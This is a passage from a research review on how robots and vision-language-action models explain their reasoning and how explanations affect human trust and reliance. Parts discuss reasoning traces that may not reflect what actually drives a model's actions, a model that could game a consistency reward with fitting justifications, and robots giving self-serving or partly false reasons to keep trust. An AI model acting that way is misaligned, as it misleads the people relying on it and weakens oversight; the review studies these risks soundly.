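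In the video study, 15 of the 23 people who saw the chart said that R5 was thinking, against 8 of the 22 who did not see it, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.050). Those who saw the chart did not rate R5 as significantly more intelligent. At the science centre, the difference in how many people said R5 was thinking was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. Wortham and colleagues had expected that showing how R5 worked would discourage people from describing it in human terms. They suggest that people assume it is easy to get around a room and were surprised by how many steps it takes.

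The science centre results are weak evidence that transparency does not make robots dull. Twelve people who saw the chart said they felt happy and ten said they felt excited, compared with five for each emotion among those who did not see it. The overall difference in reported emotions was not quite statistically significant.

Some features of the experiments weaken the evidence for better understanding:

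- One person marked all the answers. The marker did not know which group each participant was in, but an answer that repeated the chart's labels could have given it away, and there was no second marker to check the scores.
- The researchers formed the science centre groups by time period and did not assign visitors at random. Those who saw the chart were eight years younger on average, and 9 of the 27 had a science or technology degree, against 5 of the 28 others. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the matched groups in the video experiment differed by almost as much.
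- Nobody had to predict what R5 would do next. Someone could read "Detect Human" on the screen, write that R5 was detecting humans and score well without being able to tell when it was about to turn.

The questionnaire asked people whether they would want R5 in their home but did not include a trust scale. The experiments therefore support the claim that a display improves understanding, but they don't show whether better understanding changes trust.

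Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports further experiments with larger groups of people recruited online from several countries. Visual and spoken versions of R5's plan both improved understanding significantly, which makes it less likely that the early results were due to chance in small groups. But average accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any experiment.

In the thesis, Wortham also gave the robot a simple cover that made it look like a bee. People found it more likeable and more intelligent, although it behaved almost exactly as before. They also understood it better, possibly because they watched it more closely, but the display helped them less because the cover drew their attention away from it. A friendly face on a care robot may likewise draw people's attention away from a screen that shows its reasons.

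### Hearing the plan or seeing it through a phone

A screen is not much use to someone who is looking elsewhere or cannot see it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had the robot speak as it selected its behaviours. People who heard it understood the robot significantly better, an improvement comparable to that from the live chart. Speech had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive.

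Speech did surprisingly well, given that a voice can report only a tiny fraction of what a reactive planner does. People may get nearly all of the benefit just from learning that R5 is looking for humans and avoiding obstacles.

However, Wortham found in his thesis that speech also made people who watched the robot on video much more confident that they understood it. He suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. That is speculative, because accuracy rose too. But a robot that explained itself wrongly might make people just as confident, which is a good reason to record confidence and accuracy separately.

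The Bath group later put the chart in a phone app, described in *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019). The app follows R5 through the phone's camera and draws the plan next to it on the screen. It lists the drives in order of priority and lights them up as R5 uses them. Users can tap a drive to see the steps inside it.

The researchers asked 45 people to watch R5 for at least three minutes, about half of them with the app. Those with the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 on a five-point scale), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and somewhat friendlier. They were no more likely than those without it to say R5 was thinking, so the effect from the 2016 video did not recur. Rotsidis and colleagues point out that the app shows R5 still choosing actions even when it appears to be stuck.

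The app may well have improved people's understanding, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Rotsidis and colleagues conclude from the free-text answers that app users understood the robot significantly better, but they quote a selection of answers without scoring them. Some app users described R5 well, for instance as exploring and trying to detect humans. But one wrote that R5, which has no camera, was "occasionally taking pictures", as did someone without the app.

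The researchers also asked whether people would trust a robot like R5 in their home. Seventeen of the 20 app users who answered said yes, compared with 11 of 20 people without the app. Rotsidis and colleagues report this difference as significant (*p* = 0.038), but a more cautious exact test on the same numbers gives about 0.08. They suggest that the app reassured people that R5 was not recording them, although one app user thought it was taking pictures.

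NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a later phone app that draws a robot's destination, planned route or safety zone over a scene. In an experiment, 58 people viewed scenes with these overlays and answered questions such as whether an object would get in the robot's way and where a person could safely stand. Their average score was 86.5 per cent. Unlike the Bath questionnaires, these questions test prediction, which is what a patient in a corridor needs most. But the announcement gives no score for people who saw the same scenes without the app, so some of the questions may have been easy.

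### Explanations that leave something out

*Beyond Information Amount* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that people understood a robot's actions best when its explanations were under-specified, leaving out part of its reasoning. In a laboratory, 36 people watched the robot classify things according to rules, in tasks that were easy, moderate or hard. Each person saw the robot with full explanations, with under-specified ones, and with none.

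To take a hypothetical example, a robot puts red blocks in the left-hand bin unless they are large, in which case they go on the right. It picks up a large red block and moves it to the right.

- With a full explanation, it states the whole rule. The person nods and may have forgotten the rule three blocks later.
- With an under-specified explanation, it says only that this block is red but large. The person remembers that small red blocks went left, works out that size must be an exception, and can test the idea on the next block.
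- With no explanation, the person has to consider colour, size, shape, weight and the order of the blocks, and may give up.

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to the self-explanation effect, in which people understand something better when they explain it to themselves. To explain a step, a learner has to connect it to what they already know, and may discover that they can't. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reviews education research on the effect. Michelene Chi and colleagues asked school science students to explain material as they studied it, and later researchers did the same with medical students, in one case during tests. Self-explanation improved reasoning and memory. But teachers have to be careful how they ask for it, since filling in a template or choosing from a list of explanations may confuse students or take too much effort.

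In those studies, researchers asked the students to explain things. A robot that leaves a gap in its explanation relies on people to fill it unprompted, and someone who is busy or tired may not. The participants in the 2026 experiment had come to a laboratory to watch a robot, so they had reason to pay attention. They also had a rule to find, whereas a patient has no way to work out that a care robot turned round because the pharmacy had just sent it a message.

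The result fits the Bath experiments better than it might seem to, because those experiments compared a chart with no chart and so do not show that a fuller chart would have been better still. The chart in the video experiment was incomplete. It showed that Emergency Avoid had taken over from Roam, but viewers had to connect this with the bucket themselves.

Outside robotics, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025) found that partial explanations made people less likely to rely on incorrect suggestions. In the study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected mistakes in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The results varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people like to think things through, so partial explanations may help some people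 and not others. However, this is evidence about reliance, and the participants did not have to understand a robot.

An earlier experiment seems to favour fuller explanations. Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations on How Humans Understand and Evaluate Its Behavior*, had a social robot explain behaviour that was sometimes surprising or undesirable. People found the behaviour more understandable when the robot either stated what it was doing or gave a reason. The two helped about equally, and combining them helped more than either alone. But these were people's own impressions of whether the behaviour made sense, and the same explanations also made the behaviour seem more desirable. A full explanation could easily leave people more satisfied than a partial one while teaching them less.

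In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people what they would want from a robot that helps clean a kitchen. People wanted explanations when the robot surprised them, and they preferred concise ones that made its intention clear. These preferences don't settle whether seeing a robot's reasoning helps people understand it, either. A short statement of intent is a sensible default for someone who has to step out of the robot's way and has no time to work out its reasons. But someone who will work with the robot for months might learn more by working out some of the reasons themselves.

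Designers also cannot easily predict how much missing information people will be able to work out for themselves. The Bath group must have thought it obvious that a motionless robot was asleep when its lights were off and a box marked "Sleep" was lit up on the screen.

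## Does trust follow the robot's reliability?

Visitors to the science centre in Bristol never had to decide whether to take R5's advice, so they could misunderstand the robot without harm. To test whether a reasoning display calibrates trust, researchers need a robot that is sometimes wrong and people who stand to lose something by following it. If the robot were always right, more trust would always be better, and display A from the invented example would look as good as display B.

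People adjust their trust when a robot fails, even without a display, but they do so unevenly. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe a 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues in which an early drop in a robot's reliability lowered trust much more than a later one. People can therefore place different levels of trust in two robots that fail equally often. In a 2015 study by Salem and colleagues, people went along with an incompetent robot when the consequences were fairly trivial. A display has to improve on these judgments, ideally by warning people about a particular mistake before they act on it.

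### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang and colleagues built a simulation in which each participant searched a foreign town with a robot scout, over three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal, and the team had to start the search again. Putting the gear on or taking it off took about 30 seconds, so wearing it everywhere was safe but slow.

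One version of the robot was always right. The other had a camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally declared a dangerous building safe, but it never declared a safe building dangerous. When participants went into a building, they found out whether the robot had been right.

The robot's software models the search as a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), a standard way of making decisions when some facts are hidden. It stores a probability for each hidden fact, such as whether there are gunmen inside, and updates it after every sensor reading. It then estimates how each possible recommendation would affect the participant's health and the mission time, and picks the one with the best expected result. All of this is stored as numbers and labels, so a program can turn any part of it into a sentence by filling in a template.

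A made-up calculation shows how the robot's stated confidence can expose a mistake even though the robot still makes it. Suppose the software starts with a 20 per cent chance of gunmen, or odds of 1 to 4. The camera detects nobody, which the software expects in 10 per cent of buildings with gunmen and 95 per cent of buildings without. The microphone picks up hostile talk, which it expects in 60 per cent of buildings with gunmen and 10 per cent of buildings without. The odds of gunmen are now

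(1/4) × (0.10/0.95) × (0.60/0.10) ≈ 0.16,

which is a probability of about 14 per cent. If the robot declares the building safe, it does so with 86 per cent confidence. Had the microphone picked up nothing hostile, the same calculation would have given about 99 per cent. A bad camera therefore lowers the robot's confidence, but only if another sensor is working.

In the experiment, some robots gave only their verdict. Others added their confidence, for example 78 per cent, and others reported what their chemical-weapon sensor, camera and microphone had picked up. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), adds a robot that reported only what the chemical-weapon sensor and camera had picked up. It covers 202 people, each of whom worked with one version of the robot. The two papers appear to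 share most of their participants, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera. The last two rows are estimates that the papers do not give.

| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Said they understood its decisions (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
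| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| *Estimate: correct advice followed* | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| *Estimate: wrong advice followed* | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues report only how often people followed the robot overall, and on that measure the groups did not differ significantly. But the figures for correct decisions make it possible to separate good advice from bad. Someone who follows correct advice adds to both totals, and someone who rejects it adds to neither. Following wrong advice adds only to the decisions that followed the robot, and rejecting it adds only to the correct decisions. So if a share *e* of the advice is wrong, and people follow a share *F* of that wrong advice,

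decisions that followed the robot − correct decisions = *e*(2*F* − 1).

Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7 per cent. When the robot gave only its verdict, the difference is 2.3 percentage points, which implies that people followed about 57 per cent of its wrong advice. When it also gave confidence levels, the difference is −7.3 points, which implies that they followed about 28 per cent. These estimates are rough because people who died and started again may have met a different mix of good and bad advice. But whatever the error rate, the change of sign means that people followed more than half of the wrong advice without an explanation and less than half with a useful one.

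The useful explanations therefore had the same effect as display B. The gap between the share of correct advice people followed and the share of wrong advice they followed grew from about 20 percentage points to nearly 60 with three sensors and nearly 70 with confidence levels. Most of this change did not show up in the overall rate at which people followed the robot.

### Equal trust in a faulty robot and a flawless one

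In the trust ratings, people who heard only verdicts gave the flawless robot 6.39 out of 7 for ability and the faulty one 4.31. People who also heard confidence levels rated the two robots almost the same, at 6.18 and 6.15. Taken alone, these ratings might suggest that hearing confidence levels stopped people from noticing that one robot was faulty.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. This is reasonable, because a scout that misses some gunmen but signals doubt when it does is much better than one that misses them without warning. In Lee and See's terms, people's trust had become more specific, since it varied from building to building, even though their overall opinion of the robot no longer reflected how often it was wrong.

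A high overall opinion of the robot could still cause trouble later. If the microphone also broke, the robot might report with high confidence that a building full of gunmen was safe. People who had learned to rely on its confidence level would have no reason to hesitate, and they would not know what to repair. Wang and colleagues found it concerning that people who heard only confidence levels felt they understood how the robot made its decisions, although a percentage does not show that the camera is at fault.

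The robot that reported two sensors provides the best evidence here that giving a reason doesn't always win trust. It gave more information than a verdict, and participants could have worked out that the camera was unreliable, but they then had nothing to check the camera against. People trusted this robot no more than one that explained nothing, and they followed about as much of its wrong advice. In the 2019 experiment with meal recommendations, by contrast, empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. People probably judge explanations more strictly after walking into a room of gunmen than when choosing a meal.

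Excusing a system's errors may raise trust more than giving people reports they can't use. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people received an explanation before they started using an unreliable system. The explanation did not help them tell when the system was wrong, but they trusted the system more.

When the robot was always right, none of the explanations made a significant difference. People who heard its confidence levels followed 88 per cent of its advice, compared with 93 per cent for those who heard only its verdicts. This difference may be due to chance, but hearing that the robot was 78 per cent confident could plausibly have put some people off good advice.

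Two features of the study could have exaggerated the benefit of the useful explanations. According to the companion paper, researchers added the three-sensor and confidence messages in a second round, after the people who heard only verdicts had taken part. They also excluded people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. The researchers assigned 25 people to the faulty robot with confidence levels but analysed only 19. If the other six had failed every mission, the group's success rate would still have been about 74 per cent, well above the 52 per cent for verdicts alone. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the exclusions are unlikely to explain all of it.

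### Reasons for rerouting a convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, counted accepted errors directly, so their results need no such estimate. They had published one of the report's two experiments a year earlier as *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*. In that experiment, 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles, two of them unmanned, through a simulated town while watching several camera feeds for armed people and answering questions from their command.

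Planning software called RoboLeader suggested six route changes in each of three missions. Four of the six were right and two were wrong, so each participant judged 12 good suggestions and 6 bad ones in total. Participants could identify the bad suggestions from messages that command had sent them. The simulation paused while they decided, so they were not rushed.

One group of 20 saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third group saw the reason and how old the report behind it was, for example, one hour.

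| | Recommendation only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 (54%) | 1.14 (19%) | 2.65 (44%) |
| Good suggestions accepted (of 12) | 11.15 (93%) | 10.90 (91%) | 11.25 (94%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 39 points | 72 points | 50 points |
| Trust survey score | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
| Usability survey score | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

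When the robot gave its reason, people accepted about two-thirds fewer bad suggestions and still accepted nearly all the good ones. An operator can check a specific reason, such as fog, against command's messages. If command has just reported that the fog has cleared, the operator knows the detour is unnecessary.

Yet the people who judged RoboLeader most accurately gave it the lowest scores for trust and usability. They trusted it significantly less than the group who also saw the report's age, but not significantly less than the group who saw no reasons. Since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, lower trust was appropriate. The low usability scores are harder to explain, though people may have disliked having to overrule it.

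Showing the report's age did more harm than good. This is surprising, because the Army group's own model says a display should reveal weaknesses such as an old weather report. Wright and colleagues argue that the age made the situation ambiguous. A six-hour-old report of fog may or may not still be true. Command's messages resolved the question, but people who were already weighing the report's age seem to have fallen back on RoboLeader's suggestion.

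Participants' eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017) suggest two kinds of overreliance. People who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most information were more likely overwhelmed by it. A related paper on workload, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), also links greater effort to more complacent behaviour.

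Six of the twelve participants who judged all 18 suggestions correctly were in the group that saw the report's age, so some people handled the extra information well. The average of 44 per cent therefore combines people who made no mistakes with others who made many.

Accepting a bad suggestion could also be reasonable. Participants knew about events only on their current route, and the researchers had told them that RoboLeader's alternative was at least as safe. They may have thought that avoiding a possible danger was worth the risk of an unnecessary detour. In the second experiment, the map also showed events on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how many bad suggestions people accepted, and differences between individuals mattered more. Adding the report's age still seemed to make people's decisions worse. Reasons may therefore help most when people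 have little other information about their options.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but that letting them choose how much reasoning to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Someone who is overwhelmed may not realise that a shorter display would help, so designers probably have to find the right amount by testing.

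### When a robot leaves the planned route

RoboLeader asked before it changed the plan. A more independent robot may change the plan without asking first, and people then have to decide how to interpret the change. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people took part in a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The robot led each participant to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, and the participant counted possible bombs along the way.

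In a training mission, the robot crossed a river by the bridge, as planned. In the real mission, it left the planned route before the river came into view. It told half the participants that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, and said nothing to the others. The mission then either succeeded, because the team arrived two minutes early, or failed, because the riverbed contained quicksand.

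Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale at four moments in each mission. Just after the turn, trust had held steady among those who had heard the explanation but fallen among those who had not, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. By the end the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points but was still significant. Success or failure made a difference of 1.6 points.

The talking robot also gave short progress reports throughout both missions, for example that it was approaching the bridge. During training, when everything went to plan, these reports made no significant difference to trust. The explanation mattered when the robot did something that might otherwise have looked like a fault.

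This is what a good explanation should do when the detour succeeds. A robot that has found a better route deserves to keep people's trust, and those who lost trust in the silent robot were trusting it too little. The failed missions are more troubling. The robot had told people that the river had dried up, which turned out not to be fully true, yet Kox and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of explaining depended on whether the mission succeeded. At the end, trust in the robot that explained itself and failed did not differ significantly from trust in the silent robot that succeeded.

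People rated both the talking and the silent robot lower after the failure. But the two robots had made the same mistake, and the one that gave a partly false reason kept more trust. Some of that extra trust could be justified, since a robot that states its plan is more open than one that doesn't, and the scale covered honesty as well as competence. However, the explanation affected ratings of the robot's ability more than ratings of its integrity. People seem to have thought the talking robot was better at its job because it had given a reason, though it was no better at judging riverbeds.

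With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate interaction between explanation and outcome. It also measured only ratings. The participants' task was to stay close to the robot, so they could not refuse the detour or look at the river first. If they could have, the explanation might have been useful in a way that ratings do not capture, because they could have checked the claim that "the river had dried up".

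### When a robot refuses to help

A year later, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, found that explaining a robot's refusal did not protect trust at first but helped it recover. Thirty-eight people played a computer game in which they put out fires in a building with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it refused. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone evacuate the building, which was true. After 30 seconds it came to help, and the game went on as before.

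The game asked players nine times how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Average trust (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explained that someone needed help | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to being refused and only later consider the reason. This may also explain why their results differ from those of Kox and colleagues, whose participants kept their trust in the robot from the moment it explained the detour. A detour does the person following the robot no immediate harm, whereas a firefighter whose teammate doesn't come still has to deal with the fire.

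A longer questionnaire before and after the game gives weaker support for the explanation than Webb and colleagues imply. On its 100-point scale, trust fell by 6.35 points among players whose robot was busy and by 5.79 among those who heard the explanation. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The evidence for a difference in recovery therefore comes mainly from the single question players answered during the game.

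The recovered trust was deserved, because the robot really was helping someone. But the players couldn't know that, and the experiment did not include a robot that gave the same reason falsely. The two messages also differed in tone. "I'm busy" is rather rude, and a polite refusal without a reason might have done better. Webb and colleagues did not test whether players became more or less willing to rely on the robot, and with some fires the players had no choice.

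Other work on how robots can repair trust suggests that the most effective explanation may not be the most accurate. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot did not follow a person's directions. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside causes and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. A manufacturer that tested explanations only for their effect on trust would therefore have a reason to make its robots blame outside causes, even when those were not at fault.

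### Combining the results

To combine experiments, reviewers often convert each result to a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The convoy experiment shows what can go wrong if they do this only for trust ratings. The figures below, calculated from its averages and standard deviations, compare each display with the recommendation alone.

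| | Change in trust rating | Change in bad suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| With the reason | −0.45 | −1.14 |
| With the reason and its age | +0.30 | −0.26 |

A meta-analysis of trust ratings would count the better display as a failure and the worse one as a success. With the faulty scout, however, useful explanations raised trust by nearly two points on a seven-point scale and reduced how often people followed wrong advice. The average trust rating across the two experiments would be a poor measure of whether people had become better at judging the robot.

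The same difficulty affects evidence on explanations after a failure or refusal. Webb and colleagues cite a recent review that found mixed results for four ways to repair trust (apologies, denials, promises and explanations). They also describe an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four fully restored trust in a robot's integrity after repeated violations. If the robot keeps letting people down, their trust should not be fully restored, but a study that counts restored trust as success would record this outcome as a failure.

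A useful review would instead combine the shares of correct and wrong advice that people follow. Among the experiments here, only the convoy studies report both. For the scout experiment, the shares have to be estimated. The supply mission and the firefighting game provide neither, because they gave people no advice to accept or reject. The convoy and scout experiments were simulations in which a person could stop and think before deciding.

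## Is the reasoning shown the reasoning that moves the robot?

The scout's confidence levels helped people because they came from the same probabilities as its recommendations. If a separate program had generated the percentages without those probabilities, they could have looked just as convincing, but people relying on them would have learned nothing about which buildings were safe. A display can help people calibrate their trust only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects the process that produced the action.

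A faithful reason can still be wrong. The kitchen robot put a plastic bowl in the oven because it had misread the label, and that was the reason it gave, so a person could prevent the mistake by correcting the reading. If the robot had actually chosen the oven because bowls usually went there in its training, correcting the reading would not have prevented the mistake.

### A planner's log and a model's trace

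R5's chart faithfully shows the steps that selected the robot's action, because the planner reports each step as it runs it. The chart only displays these steps, so R5 would behave the same with the screen off.

A vision-language-action model has no such list of steps to report, only large arrays of numbers from which it produces words and movements. A model that reasons first receives an observation *o*, which includes the image and the instruction, and writes a trace *z*. It then chooses an action *a* with both the observation and the trace as input. The probability that it produces a particular trace and a particular action is

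*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z* | *o*) *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*).

The term *p*(*z* | *o*) is how likely the model is to write that trace, given what it observes. The term *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*) is how likely it is to choose that action, given both the trace and the observation. The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any text *z*, even text unrelated to the task, so it does not show that the reasoning affects the action. Because the action term contains *o* as well as *z*, the network can choose an action from the image alone, without using the trace. In that case *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*) = *p*(*a* | *o*), and the formula is still true.

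*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) gives the example of a fallen tree blocking a self-driving car's lane. The next lane is clear and the line between the lanes is dashed, so the car can change lanes. Suppose two cars meet this tree. The reasoning trace determines what the first car does, while the second car's actions depend only on the image. The percentages are invented.

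| | Trace decides | Image decides |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that the lane is blocked | 99% | 99% |
| Changes lanes after writing this | 99% | 99% |
| Trace and movement agree | 99% | 98% |
| Changes lanes if an engineer rewrites the trace to "the lane is clear" | 1% | 99% |

A passenger reading the screen could not tell these cars apart. Removing the tree would not help, because both cars would then report a clear lane and drive straight. To tell them apart, the engineer has to rewrite the trace while leaving the tree in place.

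The trace in the second car may still be true. If the car changes lanes because of the tree, the trace reports the cause correctly without being part of it, much as R5's chart does. But unlike R5's planner, the network doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the cause, so the car might instead have changed lanes because the vehicle in front did.

Ordinary training does little to rule this out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot arm's model to reproduce the written plans and movements in a set of demonstrations. The training score added the errors in the text to those in the movements, but did not measure whether the movements carried out the text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, point out that models trained this way have to learn the match between reasoning and action implicitly.

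The written reasons in the training data may also be reasons that nobody acted on. For their driving data, Foutter and colleagues gave Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, a picture of the road from a real drive, the path the car took over the next six seconds and a chart of its speed. They told it to explain the manoeuvre as a response to the scene, without mentioning the path or the chart. A model trained on such text learns to write plausible justifications, but it may not learn to act on them.

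### What developers claim

Google DeepMind presents readable reasoning as an advantage of its robots. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (September 2025) announced a vision-language-action model that "thinks before taking action and shows its process", and wrote that explaining this thinking in ordinary language makes the model's decisions more transparent. For example, when asked to sort laundry by colour, the robot first works out that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else in the black one. It then plans to pick up a red sweater and considers moving it closer to make it easier to grasp.

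Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* makes a similar claim about safety, that thinking through risks helps the robot act appropriately around people and makes its decisions more transparent. Google DeepMind's product page makes the transparency claim for the whole family of models.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives better evidence that a robot's thinking is useful than that it is transparent. The robot made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks when thinking was switched on. The developers explain that the model first turns a difficult instruction into a short step, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes, and then turns that step into movement. The gain suggests that writing out its reasoning affects what the robot does, but not that a particular sentence explains a particular movement.

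The developers also write that they can read the traces to see what the robot plans to do and predict its next steps. They offer this as qualitative evidence and don't count correct predictions. Researchers could easily count them by pausing the robot after it writes a trace, asking people what it will do next and comparing their answers with what it does.

Google DeepMind has since released newer models, announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026). Findings about version 1.5's traces may not apply to these newer models.

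### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's decisions, and faithful if it reflects how the robot reached them. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe roads might help a network detect fallen trees and so drive better, even though the sentences it writes have no effect on the steering. Reasoning that accurately records how the robot made a poor decision is faithful but not functional.

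The higher progress scores for Gemini Robotics 1.5 are evidence that its reasoning is functional. The explanation of the lane change is faithful only if the tree, the clear lane and the dashed line determine the manoeuvre. Foutter and colleagues expect faithfulness to matter most in rare situations, where a model has few examples to copy.

They began with a human review of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, where one of the researchers works. They compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with a later version that had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for good results. For 200 driving samples, an annotator looked at the image and both versions' explanations and judged whether the explanation had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's planned path was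 closer to an expert driver's.

If the explanations guided the driving, better driving should usually have come with better explanations. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the later version gave the better explanation. But paths also often improved when the explanation stayed the same, when neither explanation fitted the scene, or when the annotator preferred the earlier explanation. Foutter and colleagues call the connection weak and inconclusive.

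The review gives reason to suspect that the model bypasses its reasoning trace, but does not prove it, because reinforcement learning could instead have taught the model to follow the same explanation more precisely. Nobody rewrote an explanation to see whether the path changed.

### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues then built a test that requires no rewriting. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification for what it is about to do, and a decision chosen from fixed lists of manoeuvres and speed changes. It then plots a path of 24 points. The test has five checks, illustrated here with the fallen tree.

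| What must match | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| Camera image and scene description | The description mentions an empty road |
| Scene description and justification | The description mentions a tree, but the justification is about a cyclist |
| Justification and decision | The justification is that the lane is blocked, but the decision is to stay in it |
| Decision and path | The decision is to change lanes, but the path goes straight on |
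| Justification and path | The justification calls for slowing down, but the path speeds up |

The last check is still needed after the others because a decision is only a short label. "Speed adaptation" does not specify faster or slower, so a path could fit the label and still contradict the reason.

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. If a car derives its justification from the scene, its decision from the justification and its path from the decision, each should fit what came before, so a mismatch is a sign that something has gone wrong. But a car that steers from the image alone can also pass, and the car in the invented example would do so nearly every time. Foutter and colleagues accept this and describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trace to be faithful.

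To show that the trace produces the action, researchers would have to change one step and see whether the later steps change to match. If they replace "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right, whatever the image shows. Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical to train for this directly, so they use consistency instead.

Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires the path to depend only on the decision, which no useful robot could achieve. The decision "change lanes" does not specify where the road bends, so the car also needs the image to draw a path. A more reasonable definition would let the path depend on the image, as long as it does not contradict what the trace states, such as whether to change lanes.

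The check on the scene description also tests the car's perception. A car that mistakes a shadow for a tree, and changes lanes for that reason, fails the check even though its trace is faithful. A faithful trace is therefore sure to pass only if the car also perceives the road correctly. A passenger would want to know about both unfaithful traces and perception errors, but an engineer would fix them differently.

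### Training a model to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues automated the checks so that they could use them in training. They had Gemini label 40,000 driving records as consistent or inconsistent on each check. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators between 87 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's labels and used it to reward the driving model for consistent traces during reinforcement learning. They also rewarded accurate paths.

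They trained the model on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. For comparison, they also trained the same starting model with other rewards.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for accurate paths | Rewarded for reasoning like the reference text | Rewarded for consistency and accurate paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all five checks | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
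| Description fitted the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Path fitted the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Average path error (lower is better) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

Training for consistency raised the share of fully consistent traces by 18 percentage points over training for accurate paths alone, but by only about 4 points over the best alternative. It also made the paths slightly less accurate, by about 5 per cent according to Foutter and colleagues, though their averages imply just under 4. Even after this training, nearly four traces in ten failed at least one check.

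Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini accepts. A more basic problem is that the training rewards a test that an unfaithful model can pass. The driving model could improve its score by acting on its justifications or by writing justifications that fit whatever it was going to do anyway, and the percentages don't show which happened.

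Foutter and colleagues also tested the models on unexpected hazards by having Gemini add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 pictures of German roads. In one picture with a cyclist, the model trained only for accurate paths produced a trace that called for slowing down, but its planned path sped up. Alpamayo's trace called for yielding, but its path steered without braking. Either trace would have falsely reassured a passenger. The model trained for consistency planned to brake, as its trace indicated.

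That picture is not typical of any model's results. The model trained for consistency recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but in a test of this size that is about five scenes compared with three. The models had never been trained on AI-generated pictures, and no car moved in any of the tests, so the researchers treat the result only as a sign of the effect's direction.

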